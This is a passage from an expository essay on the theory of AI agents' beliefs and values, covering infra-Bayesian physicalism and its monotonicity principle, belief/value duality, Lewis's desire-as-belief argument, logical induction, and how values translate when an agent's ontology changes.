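The two readings can also lead an agent to choose different actions. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment with a safe action, which gives a reward of 1, and a perilous one, which gives a reward of 2 but half the time ends the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards at step t are multiplied by 2^−t, so always choosing the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. On the death reading, always choosing the perilous action is worth only 2/3. On the ignorance reading, the agent assumes the worst continuation, which gives 1 at every step because this environment has no lower reward. Always choosing the perilous action is then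 worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it. If a reward of 0 were possible and no reward were negative, the readings would agree, because the worst continuation would be worth 0, the same as death.

The ignorance reading also has a computational advantage. A program can report 0 until somebody presses the button and 1 afterwards. These reports never fall and eventually reach the right utility, although a report of 0 is never final. If programs can approximate the agent's beliefs and a non-negative utility function from below in this way, a program can also approximate the Choquet value of the agent's best policy from below. On the death reading, this is generally impossible if rewards can be negative.

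Ignorance alone doesn't require pessimism, as Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge. The agent could rescale 0.6 and 0.3 to 2/3 and 1/3, which would give an expected utility of 8 in the example of the lights. So the values an agent can have depend on its semimeasure, what it takes the gap to mean, and how cautious it is about the gap.

### Computations instead of percepts

Kosoy and Alexander Appel published *infra-Bayesian physicalism* in late 2021, and Kosoy explained it in a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 14). The theory combines worst-case choice with a new ontology, and this combination originally ruled out far more values than either reading of AIXI's semimeasures does.

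An infra-Bayesian agent's belief is a set of *contributions*, which are like probability functions except that their values may add up to less than 1. The agent doesn't treat any contribution in the set as more likely than another. It picks the policy whose worst expected result across the set is best. This suits an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent is smaller than the world, so it can't have a complete hypothesis about it, but a set of contributions can specify some features of the world and leave the rest open.

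In the physicalist part of the theory, an agent's utility depends on which computations the universe runs and what they output, whereas AIXI's utility depends on its percepts. If pain is a computation, a physicalist agent can care about a stranger's pain without ever observing it. An agent that wants diamonds would care about computations that simulate diamonds, according to whichever theory of physics its designer used to define them. The utility function doesn't refer directly to atoms or fields, so different hypotheses can describe the universe in terms of these or anything else.

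The agent therefore needs a way to tell which computations a physical universe is running. Kosoy and Appel's *bridge transform* does this, starting from the agent's joint beliefs about physics and the outputs of computations. Roughly, a computation is running if something in the physical world depends on its output. For example, someone who arranges tiles in seven rows of nine needs 63 tiles. She couldn't have used 63 if 7 × 9 had been 42, so the universe is running the computation 7 × 9.

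Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if a certain program outputs 1, and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 0, and the agent has no idea which it outputs. These probabilities differ by 0.6, so the program must be running with probability at least 0.6. The original bridge transform allows any probability from there up to 1. Someone who examined the lamp more closely might find that the exact shade of its light also depends on the program. Kosoy and Appel wanted a more detailed description of the world to narrow the agent's uncertainty without ever contradicting its earlier beliefs, so they always left open the possibility that more computations are running than the agent has found.

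To ask whether the universe is running a program, an agent needs beliefs in the form of sets of contributions. An agent with a single probability function would find that more or less every program is always running. For example, an agent that is certain that 2 + 2 = 4 can't consider a world in which the answer is different, so it can't use the state of the world to test whether anything depends on the answer. The agent has to be ignorant of the program's output in a way that no probability expresses.

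### The monotonicity principle

The original transform and worst-case choice together have a disturbing consequence. Suppose a program simulates a person being tortured. It costs 10 if it runs at all, and further runs of the same program cost nothing extra. Somebody offers the agent a deal in which the agent runs the program and a child gets a treat worth 1. The results depend on whether the program is already running somewhere:

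| | Already running | Not already running |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the deal | −10 | 0 |
| Accept the deal | −9 | −9 |

An agent with a credence of 0.01 that the program is already running would expect −0.1 from refusing and −9 from accepting, so it would refuse. But the physicalist agent can't rule out that the program is already running, and it compares only the worst outcome of each choice. That outcome is −10 for refusing and −9 for accepting, so it accepts. The treat counts in full because, in the worst case, no other child is already having exactly the same experience.

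This is an instance of the *monotonicity principle*, in which the agent acts as if running more computations could never make things worse. In effect, it can't assign negative value to anything. It treats the destruction of the universe as the worst possible outcome, and never counts adding a separate world as bad, however miserable that world is. If the agent is selfish, its own death is the worst outcome for it, and an extra copy of itself can never do harm. In Kosoy and Appel's version, a selfish agent judges a situation by how well its best-off copy is doing.

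Kosoy illustrated the restriction with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green one. The agent may prefer either room, but it must value having both experiences at least as much as having only one. It must also value having one at least as much as having neither, so it can't prefer not existing to being in the red room.

The torture example assumes that repeating a computation adds nothing to its value. If each run added another 10 to the total harm, the agent would refuse the deal however many runs already existed. But a weaker assumption would be enough. If the total harm were 10 times the square root of the number of runs, and a million were already taking place, one more would add only about 0.005, and the agent would still accept. Some assumption like this is plausibly right, because a computer that performs every step twice to check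 for errors doesn't seem to cause twice as much suffering.

Kosoy accepted that the principle conflicts with the preferences people seem to have, since we can easily imagine worlds worse than no world at all. In 2021, she and Appel suggested four possible responses, starting with the one they found most plausible:

- People aren't perfect physicalists. Evolution had no need to make them so, and a theory of their values might have to describe agents that treat their own point of view as special.
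- The formalism contains a mistake. Removing the extra possibilities would be an easy way to avoid the principle, but they expected this to interfere with learning.
- No agent can be certain what follows death. Someone who seems to prefer death to suffering may really give some probability to an afterlife, which keeps death from being the worst outcome.
- The principle is correct, and we should accept its consequences.

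The third response seems weak when applied to the torture program. Someone who would refuse the deal would do so because she thinks running the program would add something terrible to the world, not because of what happens after she dies.

Kosoy and Appel also argued that an AI that obeyed the principle might usually do what its user wanted. Resources spent on creating misery can't be spent on creating happiness, so the AI would normally have no reason to create misery. It would make the wrong choice if its only options were destroying everything and something even worse, but it would face that choice only if something had already gone badly wrong. They noted an exception in which an AI serves several people by building a separate world for each. If Alice's world contained things that Bob considered atrocities, the AI wouldn't count them against that world on Bob's behalf.

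This argument depends on the AI's options. In the deal above, it has no better use for the computer, and somebody is rewarding it for running the program. Anyone who wanted suffering could offer the AI similar deals.

Kosoy later emphasised that infra-Bayesianism implies the principle only if the agent must also allow that any computation might be running somewhere. She made this assumption because it gave the theory good mathematical properties when an agent moved to a more detailed ontology, and she suspected that learning required those properties.

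### A repair and its cost

Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents a version of the theory without the principle, using mathematics that Kosoy devised. It replaces the original bridge transform, which it calls "liberal", with a "conservative" one that treats a program as not running unless the agent's hypothesis requires it to run. The program connected to the lamp now runs with probability exactly 0.6, instead of anything from 0.6 to 1. If nothing in the agent's hypothesis depends on the torture program, refusing the deal is worth 0 and accepting it is worth −9, so the agent refuses. Selfish agents can also care about all their copies instead of only the one that is best off.

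Ogren proves that the conservative transform can produce every hypothesis that is consistent about which outputs are possible and specifies a program's output only if that program is running. This includes hypotheses in which particular programs are not running, which the liberal transform can't produce.

The conservative transform repairs the liberal one but gives up a property that motivated it. Under the liberal transform, narrowing the agent's beliefs could only narrow its conclusions about what is running. With the repair, learning more can introduce a possibility that the agent had excluded when it knew less. Suppose an agent using the conservative transform knows nothing about a program's output or its connection to physics. It concludes confidently that nothing physical depends on the program. If it then learns that the output is 1, it concludes that the program is running.

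The repair also leaves the agent choosing by the worst case. If the agent's physical hypothesis leaves entirely open whether a computer on a distant planet is running the torture program, then the worst case is still that the program is running, and the agent will still accept the deal. The conservative transform stops the theory from adding this possibility to every hypothesis, but a hypothesis could still include it because the agent doesn't know what is happening in distant places. How often this would happen depends on which hypotheses the agent starts with and what it can learn.

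Nobody has yet proved much about how such an agent learns. In learning theory, an agent's *regret* is how much worse it does than if it had known the best policy from the start. A useful theorem would show that regret stays small. Ogren calls the lack of a connection to learning theory the biggest remaining gap in infra-Bayesian physicalism. There is also no proof that the conservative transform is the only one with the properties a bridge transform should have. Kosoy thinks that part of the monotonicity principle still holds as a limit on learning, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can never learn with confidence that it isn't.

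## Whether beliefs and values can be separated

A woman who turns down cheap fire insurance may be sure that her house won't burn down, or she may not care if it does. Her refusal fits both explanations. Any claim that an agent's beliefs rule out some of its values assumes that we can, in principle, tell the two apart. If choices are the only evidence, this is often impossible.

### Trading probability for utility

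Suppose a stallholder thinks sun and rain are equally likely tomorrow. She can sell ice cream, which earns £10 if it is sunny and nothing if it rains, or newspapers, which earn £4 either way. Each pound has a utility of 1 for her, whatever the weather. The man at the next stall has the same options but thinks sun is twice as likely as rain. A pound is worth half as much to him on a sunny day as on a rainy one, because he spends sunny evenings in the park and rainy ones in the pub.

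| | Sunny | Rainy | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her credence | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| Her utility from ice cream | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Her utility from newspapers | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| His credence | 2/3 | 1/3 | |
| His utility from ice cream | 5 | 0 | 10/3 |
| His utility from newspapers | 2 | 4 | 8/3 |

His expected utilities would be two thirds of hers whatever goods they could sell, so they will always make the same choice, even though they disagree about the weather and about what money is worth.

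This is an instance of what Taylor calls *belief/value duality*. Her construction doubles the weight of some worlds, rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and halves the utility of everything in those worlds. Any other positive factor would also work. For example, we could describe the woman as 99.9% sure of sun if we also said that a pound was worth 999 times less to her on a sunny day. Taylor adds that we could even give every agent the same utility function and attribute all the differences between them to their beliefs.

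More evidence about the weather won't make the two stallholders choose differently from each other. If both hear a forecast and update on it in the same way, his odds of sun remain twice hers, and his lower utility on sunny days still cancels the difference.

The duality depends on the ontology. The man gives £4 a utility of 2 in the sun and 4 in the rain. If the outcomes in his ontology were only sums of money, he couldn't have this utility function, because it would assign two utilities to the same outcome. His outcomes have to include the weather as well. Taylor's formula has the same requirement, since it defines an outcome's utility in terms of the world in which it occurs.

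### State-dependent utility

Economists call a utility function like the man's *state-dependent*. Savage's method of deriving credences from preferences can assign the wrong credences to someone with such a function. If someone is indifferent between winning £10 if it is sunny and winning £10 if it rains, the method assigns her a credence of 1/2 in each. This is right for the woman. But the man's credence in sun is 2/3, and he is indifferent too, because 2/3 × 5 = 1/3 × 10.

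Savage's axioms can't exclude the man, because they restrict only preferences, and his preferences among bets are the same as hers. The method gets his credence wrong because it also assumes that each outcome has the same value in every state. In a 1971 letter to Savage, the economist Robert Aumann described a husband for whom this assumption is false. His wife is about to have a dangerous operation, and money would mean little to him without her. So he would rather bet on her survival than on a fair coin, even if he thought the chances were equal.

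We can repair this case by treating "£100 and she is alive" and "£100 and she is dead" as different outcomes. But Savage's theory needs preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states, including one in which the operation kills her and she is alive afterwards. It is hard to have a preference about that. In *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics*, Schwarz observes that the difference between Savage's theory and Jeffrey's isn't very important technically, as long as Savage's outcomes include anything an agent may care about. But including all of that allows the stallholders' beliefs and values to trade places.

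We also can't always tell which outcomes have a constant value, as the statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 with an example about exchange rates. In a simplified version, a dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 200 yen tomorrow, and a trader is indifferent between getting $1 if the rate is 100 and getting $1 if it is 200. If dollars have a constant value for her, her credence in each rate is 1/2, and she values a prize of 100 yen twice as much at the first rate, where it buys a dollar, as at the second, where it buys half a dollar. If yen have a constant value for her instead, her credences are 2/3 in the first rate and 1/3 in the second. Her preferences among bets are the same on both descriptions.

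Giving an agent more choices can sometimes show which of two combinations of beliefs and values it has. Suppose both stallholders have already brought newspapers and will earn £4 whatever happens. The woman doesn't mind whether it rains, but the man hopes it will. If each had a button that makes it rain, he would press his and she would have no reason to press hers. Taylor's construction applies to features of the world that the agent's actions don't affect, so the more of the world an agent can control, the fewer ways there are to redescribe its beliefs and values.

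### What a ranking of all propositions leaves open

Jeffrey's theory ranks every proposition, so it covers hopes as well as choices and would distinguish the two stallholders. But the same preferences can still fit different probabilities and utilities. Demski explains why in *Probability Is Real, and Value Is Complex*, using an idea he credits to the researcher Scott Garrabrant. Each event has two numbers, its probability P and the product Q of its probability and utility. If two events can't both happen, we add their numbers to get P and Q for "one or the other". The agent ranks events by utility, which is Q/P. We can add the same multiple of each event's Q to its P without changing this ranking, as long as no probability becomes negative.

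In Demski's example, a traveller at a fork doesn't know which of two equally likely worlds she is in. In one, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In the other, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. She hasn't decided yet, and thinks that she is equally likely to take either path. Demski rotates the pairs of numbers by 30 degrees, but adding half of Q to P shows the same effect with simpler figures:

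| Event | Probability | Utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, golden city | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Left, swamp | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.67 |
| Right, village | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |
| Right, bandits | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |

Going left was worth 0.25 and going right −0.25. They are now worth about 0.22 and −0.29, so she still goes left. Under the new description she is more optimistic, but good outcomes matter less to her and bad ones matter more.

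The new description also correlates the traveller's choice with whether the city exists. The probability that it exists is now 2/3 if she goes left and 2/7 if she goes right, although her choice can't affect what somebody built there long ago. When a reader of the post asked how such a correlation could arise, Demski agreed that it was weird but replied that it follows from Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms. Most people would reject the new description because of this correlation, and they would probably be right, but they would be relying on what they know about cities and paths, not on the traveller's preferences alone.

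The range of such redescriptions depends on whether utilities are bounded. Adding c × Q to P multiplies the probability of an event with utility V by 1 + cV. If utilities range from −1 to 1, any c between −1 and 1 keeps the probabilities positive. If they are unbounded in both directions, every c except 0 makes some probability negative, so the agent's preferences determine one probability function. De Blanc's theorem gives a reason to avoid unbounded utilities, but the preferences of an agent with bounded utilities fit more than one set of beliefs.

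### Desire as belief

Perhaps beliefs and desires are hard to separate because desires are beliefs about what would be good. In *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, Lewis (1999) described a department choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded, while Meane is quite the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane, against your feelings, because you believe that hiring Meane would be good. This seems to show that a belief can move you to act without a desire. Lewis, who defended the view associated with David Hume that only desires move us to act, replied that some desires are warm and others cold, and that your wish to hire the best candidate is a cold one.

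An opponent of Hume could say that this cold desire is just your belief that hiring Meane would be good. Lewis put this view into an equation, the *desire-as-belief thesis*: the strength of your desire for A, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals your credence that A would be good.

Lewis argued that the equation can't continue to hold under Bayesian updating, and gave a simpler version of the argument in 1996. Suppose your credence is 0.5 that the department will hire Meane and 0.6 that hiring Meane would be good, and you treat the two questions as independent.

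1. According to the thesis, your desire for the department to hire Meane has a strength of 0.6. The thesis must also hold after you learn something new.
2. Lewis assumes *invariance*, the principle that learning that A is true doesn't change how much you desire A.
3. So your credence that hiring Meane would be good must stay the same if you learn that the department has done it. The two questions must be independent, as they are at the start.
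4. An informant now tells you that it is false that the department will hire Meane and that this would be good. The message rules out one of four possibilities, which had a credence of 0.3. Your credence that hiring Meane would be good falls to 0.3/0.7, about 0.43. If you then learned that the department had hired Meane, it would fall to 0.

The questions are no longer independent, so the thesis and invariance can't both be true of you. Almost any uncertain agent could receive a message like this. In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) describe an agent that keeps to the thesis as epistemically paralysed, because it can't revise its beliefs in the Bayesian way. The exceptions, named in the title of *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*, are trivial. They are, roughly, agents with no uncertainty about what matters and agents with no preferences.

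In *Desire-as-belief revisited* (2009), Bradley and List replied by splitting each possible world into its plain facts and its evaluative state, which determines how good any collection of facts is. If your credences about the facts are independent of your credences about what is good, then learning a plain fact never changes your view of what is good, and the thesis is consistent with invariance for propositions about plain facts. The informant's message in step 4 causes trouble only because it mixes a fact with an evaluation.

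This independence is a demanding condition, because working with Meane for a year might persuade you that kindness matters more in a colleague than you had thought, and the construction doesn't allow for that. Bradley and List don't claim that people can always keep questions of fact and value apart. Where the two are correlated, they think we should give up invariance instead. For example, an athlete who is poor at sprinting but good at the high jump may prefer worlds in which the high jump counts for more towards being a good decathlete. If she learns that she will sprint well after all, she may prefer worlds in which sprinting counts for more. Unsurprisingly, learning what is true changes what she would like to be good. So Lewis's premise fails in exactly the cases where his argument depends on it.

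Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, went further and argued that invariance is inconsistent with the standard formulation of the decision theory Lewis used. In that formulation, utility measures how welcome a proposition would be as news. Something you already know is no longer news, so its utility is 0 however much you wanted it before. This removes the invariance premise from Lewis's argument but does not establish the thesis he attacked, because Stefánsson and Bradley also refute every version of that thesis that allows only two levels of goodness.

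The remaining versions treat goodness as a matter of degree. Suppose an operation is equally likely to have a result with a goodness of 10 or one with a goodness of 2. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, held that your desire for the operation should match its expected goodness, 6, rather than the probability that it is good. He argued that both followers and opponents of Hume should accept this because it is consistent with decision theory. *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* shows that Broome's version also becomes trivial when combined with three conditions that seem reasonable, so the dispute is now about those conditions.

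Hájek and Pettit's own solution is to let the meaning of "good" depend on the agent's state of mind. Lewis's argument holds the proposition "hiring Meane would be good" fixed while your credences change. If "good" partly refers to your own attitudes, the proposition changes as you learn, possibly in a way that preserves the equation. Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it too easy, because the belief would then not have to be about what is *objectively* good. Hájek and Pettit answer that several serious theories of ethics do treat "good" or "right" as depending on the speaker. But if they are right, your belief that something is good is partly a belief about yourself, and perhaps about your desires.

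They also connect this debate with the freedom in Jeffrey's theory, where several pairs of credences and utilities represent the same agent equally well. An equation between a desire and a credence can hold for one pair and fail for another. They compare this with the claim that water freezes at 0 degrees, which is true only on the Celsius scale. Lewis's argument therefore counts against one simple equation, but it doesn't establish that a mind contains beliefs and desires as separate parts. *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997) strengthens Lewis's result and also suggests some ways to escape it. One is to say that the result applies only to hyper-idealised rational agents, which leaves the question open for agents that have to work out what follows from their beliefs.

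### Bets on what nobody can prove

In 2016, Garrabrant, Taylor and three colleagues published *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. It works like a market in which a share in a statement pays £1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the agent's credence. Each day, a theorem prover publishes more proofs. The traders are programs that place orders based on past prices, and more of them join each day. The market then sets prices at which the traders as a group can make almost no profit from that day's orders, whatever turns out to be true. As a result, no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

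For example, a share in "the trillionth digit of π is 7" should cost about 10p until traders have had time to compute the digit, unless one of them finds a pattern in the digits. When the theorem prover determines the digit, the price goes to £1 if it is 7 and to zero otherwise.

The usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute some statements. One example is the *continuum hypothesis*, the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Trading still limits what its price can be. If the hypothesis and its negation each cost 60p, a trader could sell one share of each for £1.20 and owe only £1, whichever was true. Traders will keep doing this until the prices add up to £1. The price of the hypothesis eventually settles somewhere between £0 and £1, at a point that depends on how the designer set up the market.

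Taylor notes that thinking for longer changes an agent's credence in an undecidable statement, so the credence isn't a fixed starting point. But thinking doesn't force all agents towards the same credence, so the credence is also unlike an ordinary belief about arithmetic. Beliefs and values would be easier to separate if we could fix an agent's opinions about undecidable statements in advance. However, we usually can't tell which statements are undecidable, and Taylor reports that researchers have tried and failed to reproduce logical induction by Bayesian updating from a fixed prior.

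She thinks values behave in the same way. Suppose we add a symbol for "better than" to the market's language, with the axioms that the relation is transitive and that nothing is better than itself. Shares in "tea is better than coffee", "coffee is better than juice" and "juice is better than tea" might each start at 70p. At most two of these claims can be true, so a trader can sell one share of each for £2.10 and owe at most £2. At least one price has to fall, even though nobody has learned anything about the drinks. Which one falls depends on the other traders' bets.

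This example supports Taylor only because "better than" has no definition. Suppose a designer instead tells the agent to heat a room if the trillionth digit of π is even and otherwise to leave it cold. The agent's estimate of the value of heating the room will start halfway up the scale and later jump to the top or the bottom, but its goal stays the same, and it has only learned what that goal requires. Logical induction therefore gives no reason to expect an agent's values to change if it has an exact definition of its goal and keeps it.

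Few people have an exact definition of what they want, so Taylor's model may fit them better. Even then, we could say that someone with circular opinions about drinks had no settled preference and is now forming one. Or we could define her values as the prices the market would eventually reach. Her values would then be fixed by definition, but no program can compute all those final prices, so nobody could write her values down in advance or check whether another agent shared them.

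Logical induction is also a theory of belief that doesn't include actions, and it is far too slow to use. It shows that a well-behaved reasoner can have opinions that the evidence doesn't force but reflection can change. The mathematics can't establish whether human values, or those of a trained AI, are opinions of this kind.

### Looking inside

Many of the limits on an agent's values are the same however we separate its beliefs from its values. If an agent can't distinguish a brood with an even number of young from one with an odd number, neither its credences nor its utilities can depend on the difference, so changing one and adjusting the other to compensate won't remove the limit.

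Dividing an agent's unbounded utilities by large numbers and multiplying the probabilities by the same numbers doesn't avoid De Blanc's theorem either. Each hypothesis contributes as much to expected utility as before, and the contributions still add up to infinity. If the numbers are large enough to bound the utilities, the new probabilities also have an infinite total, so we can't rescale them to add up to 1.

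If choices are our only evidence, we can say which combinations of belief and value are impossible, but not whether the belief or the value is responsible. For example, a woman who refuses cheap fire insurance will refuse it whether we describe her as certain that there won't be a fire or as indifferent to losing her house.

However, an agent's choices may not fully determine its beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Rejecting Representationalism* that we shouldn't define credences and utilities as whatever numbers best fit an agent's preferences. We could represent a cash machine as a tireless human teller, but it still wouldn't be one. Or suppose Sherlock Holmes's preferences satisfy all the axioms, and his beliefs and desires are replaced by Moriarty's while his preferences stay the same. A theorem that uses only preferences would still assign him his old beliefs and desires.

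Meacham and Weisberg point out that beliefs are connected to fear, anger, memory and perception as well as to choice. Many people would leave a room rather than brush a cockroach off a desk, even though they know it is harmless. These connections provide further evidence about what a person believes and values. For example, if the woman is astonished when she smells smoke, she had probably ruled out a fire, whereas if she calmly picks up her coat, she may never have cared much about the house.

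A computer program might store probabilities and utilities separately, which would let us change one at a time. If we raise a robot's stored probability of rain, it should carry an umbrella more often, bring in the washing earlier and sell fewer ice creams. If we lower the value it places on money, only its ice cream sales should change. Because the stored probability affects several behaviours, we would have good reason to call it a belief, even if another description fitted the robot's sales equally well.

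Some agents don't store beliefs and values separately. *Q-learning*, a common reinforcement learning method, gives an agent one number for each action in each situation, which estimates the total reward that will follow. Taylor suggests that even the parts of a human brain that seem to hold values may work somewhat like this. A stallholder who worked this way would remember only that selling ice cream is worth 5 and selling newspapers is worth 4. If she heard that the profit on newspapers had risen to £6, she couldn't combine this with beliefs about the weather, and would have to sell newspapers for a few days to update her estimate. A stallholder with separate beliefs and values could switch to newspapers that morning. The test can show that an agent keeps beliefs and values separate, but brains and trained networks may well do so for only some decisions.

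## What happens to values when the ontology changes

A robot that stores its beliefs and values separately has a problem if somebody replaces its whole model of the world, because its utility function still refers to the old model. De Blanc's imagined temperature agent, whose goal refers to the movement of atoms, has this problem once it adopts quantum physics. It can still predict the results of its actions, but it can't work out which result it wants.

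De Blanc thought anyone building a capable agent would face this problem. A programmer can write a utility function by hand only for an ontology she understands, usually one she designed. But an agent that could never improve on her ontology wouldn't be very powerful. So he looked for a systematic way to translate a utility function from an old ontology into a new one.

### A map from new states to old ones

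De Blanc's method applies to *finite-state models*, which have a finite list of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to a state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives an observation whose probability depends only on the current state.

The translation is a stochastic map φ, which gives each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The utility of a new state n is the average utility of the old states o under this distribution:

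U′(n) = Σ φ(o | n) × U(o)

De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models had the same structure, φ should match each state with its counterpart, and if they had nearly the same structure, φ should come close to doing so.

To find such a map, he added a second one, ψ, from old states to new. (He wrote it as φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse.) A good pair of maps lets each model approximate the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, we can translate the current state into the old model with φ, apply the action there, and translate the result back with ψ. This prediction should nearly match the new model's own, and the same should hold in the other direction. A state and its translation should also lead to similar observations.

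De Blanc measured the mismatch by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of an approximate distribution q from a true distribution p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(i) × log(p(i) / q(i))

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it grows without limit as the probability q gives to something that really happens approaches zero. De Blanc added up the divergences in both directions for all states, actions and observations, and looked for the φ and ψ with the smallest total.

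He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. The agent can step left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

De Blanc's program started with random maps and improved them by small changes. It got stuck at several different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave the map in the first two columns below. The last column applies this map to a goal de Blanc didn't consider, that of standing in the old third place:

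| New place | Matching old place | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | Left end | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Second | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | Second (0.503) or third (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| Fourth | Third | 0 | 1 |
| Right end | Right end | 1 | 0 |

The goal of de Blanc's agent is still to stand at the right end of the corridor, as most people would expect. De Blanc thought someone could perhaps argue for the place next to it, since the corridor is longer than the agent believed, but that any other answer would be counterintuitive.

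The other goal translates less well. In a corridor of four places, the third place is both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, so the agent never had to choose between these descriptions. In a corridor of five, they refer to different places. The map gives the middle place about half as much utility as the place next to the right end, so an agent that wanted to be two steps from the left end would reject this translation.

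The map is also less accurate than the result for the right end suggests. A step right from the new middle place always leads to the fourth place, but the detour through the old model gives that outcome a probability of only 0.36 and gives the right end about 0.50. De Blanc observed that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. Each end does come back as itself every time, but the new middle place does so only 28% of the time.

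De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and hoped it would be a starting point. The method is intractable for large models, and it assumes that the agent keeps the same actions and observations. He left open how to handle new sensors, time steps of different lengths, continuous quantities, and large models with many structured parts. The method therefore doesn't yet apply to the temperature agent, whose old and new theories both use continuous quantities.

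In an early online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter asked why de Blanc had chosen this divergence, which changes if p and q are swapped. Another thought that changing ontologies raised so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms was at least highly premature.

### Refinement, replacement and warps

A new ontology *refines* an old one if each new state falls within exactly one old state, and grouping the new states this way reproduces the old model's predictions. An animal that can count its young refines its ontology when it learns to recognize each one by smell. Its old values can carry over exactly, because it can give each new state the utility of the old state that contains it. Refinement doesn't require the animal to change its values, but it may start to value the new states differently,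 just as an agent that learns about neutrons may start to value carbon-14 diamonds differently from other diamonds.

In a *replacement*, no map preserves the structure of the old model. For example, suppose we try to match each of the new corridor's five places with exactly one of the old corridor's four. The left ends must match, because the agent sees the same thing there. Three steps to the right then take the agent to the right end of the old corridor but only to the fourth place in the new one, where it sees no end. No exact match exists, so any translation has to distort something.

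Taylor calls this distortion a *warp*. Her example is someone who believes a house has fewer rooms than it does and is wrong about how they connect. Matching the imagined floor plan to the real one requires stretching some parts and squeezing others. She argues that physics has gone through changes of this kind, and that the step from Newton's mechanics to relativity is a clear case.

In Newton's physics, everyone shares the same time, but in relativity, someone travelling at 80% of the speed of light ages six years while ten years pass on Earth. Suppose an agent wants a woman to have as many happy years as possible. If it translates "years" as years on Earth, it should put her on a spaceship at that speed, because 60 years by her watch would last 100 years on Earth. If it counts years by her watch, and cares only about what happens before a certain date on Earth, it should forbid her to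 travel. At the speed of a car, the two translations give almost exactly the same count, so the agent's earlier experience may not have favoured either.

We could try to choose the translation with the least distortion, as de Blanc did. Taylor doubts that this solves the problem, because someone has to decide how to measure distortion, and she thinks this decision is more like a preference than something rationality can settle. For example, de Blanc's measure gives every state the same weight, even those the agent hardly ever visits. Giving more weight to the states it visits often would be just as reasonable, and could lead to a different translation.

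Her objection matters only when reasonable measures lead to different conclusions about what the agent should do. Any measure that gives enough weight to what the agent sees will match the right end of one corridor with the right end of the other. But reasonable measures could easily lead to different conclusions about the spaceship, because each translation of "years" keeps some properties of Newtonian time and loses others.

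### Keeping the old ontology

An agent could avoid an ontological crisis by never leaving its first ontology. If its prior and its utility function refer to the same ontology, every hypothesis it can consider already has a utility. When it observes something surprising, it will either become more and more confused or find a more complicated explanation in the old terms.

In the corridor, such an agent might conclude that there are four places but that the second is sticky, so that crossing it always takes an extra step. The new second and middle places then both count as the old second place. But it could equally well conclude that the third place is sticky, in which case the new middle place counts as the old third. Both hypotheses fit everything the agent can observe, so its prior determines where it goes if it wants to stand in the old third place. The agent still needs a translation,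 which it now makes by choosing a hypothesis.

This agent always has a well-defined goal, but the goal may no longer refer to what its builders meant. The diamond maker that could believe only in classical atoms had this problem when it concluded that its world was a simulation.

Wei Dai, in *Ontological crisis in humans*, suggests that people also keep their old ontology, but in a more flexible way. He imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model and utility function both refer to everyday objects. When a prankster upgrades the model to particle physics, the robot crashes because its utility function takes a list of coins as input but receives a list of particles.

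People can learn physics without their values breaking down. According to Dai, this is because they keep their everyday model and values and add rules for using physics when they need it. Someone can use physics to work out how long a kettle will take to boil without deciding which movements of particles count as pain. Dai thinks everyday models treat oneself, other people and mere matter as basic kinds of thing. An agent with such a model can easily be selfish, because one object in the model is labelled "self". An agent that modelled only particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

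Dai calls this arrangement clever but doubts that it would keep working if people could copy or merge their minds. Suppose a town gives each person one vote, and a woman makes 1,000 copies of herself. The everyday model has no rule for whether the copies should share one vote or have 1,000.

### Rescuing the utility function

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky recommends that if something you value turns out to consist of something else, you should by default value what it consists of in the same way. He imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. He argues that they need not despair that the universe contains only particles and no real heat, because the motion of the particles in a warm bath is its heat, so they already have what they wanted.

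Someone who imagines tiny balls bouncing won't feel warmth, but Yudkowsky doesn't think this matters. People's emotions respond to the model they were born with, and nobody should expect that model to match fundamental physics. He suggests that people can imagine warmth whenever they imagine fast-moving particles, until they associate the two.

The rule is about what people should do. Yudkowsky accepts that an agent could instead stop valuing warmth and still be consistent. An agent that valued the motion of particles would be consistent too, so consistency alone gives a confused person no reason to prefer one to the other. Yudkowsky appeals instead to the person's existing intuitions, and thinks that person will find it more sensible to keep caring about warmth than to care about nothing.

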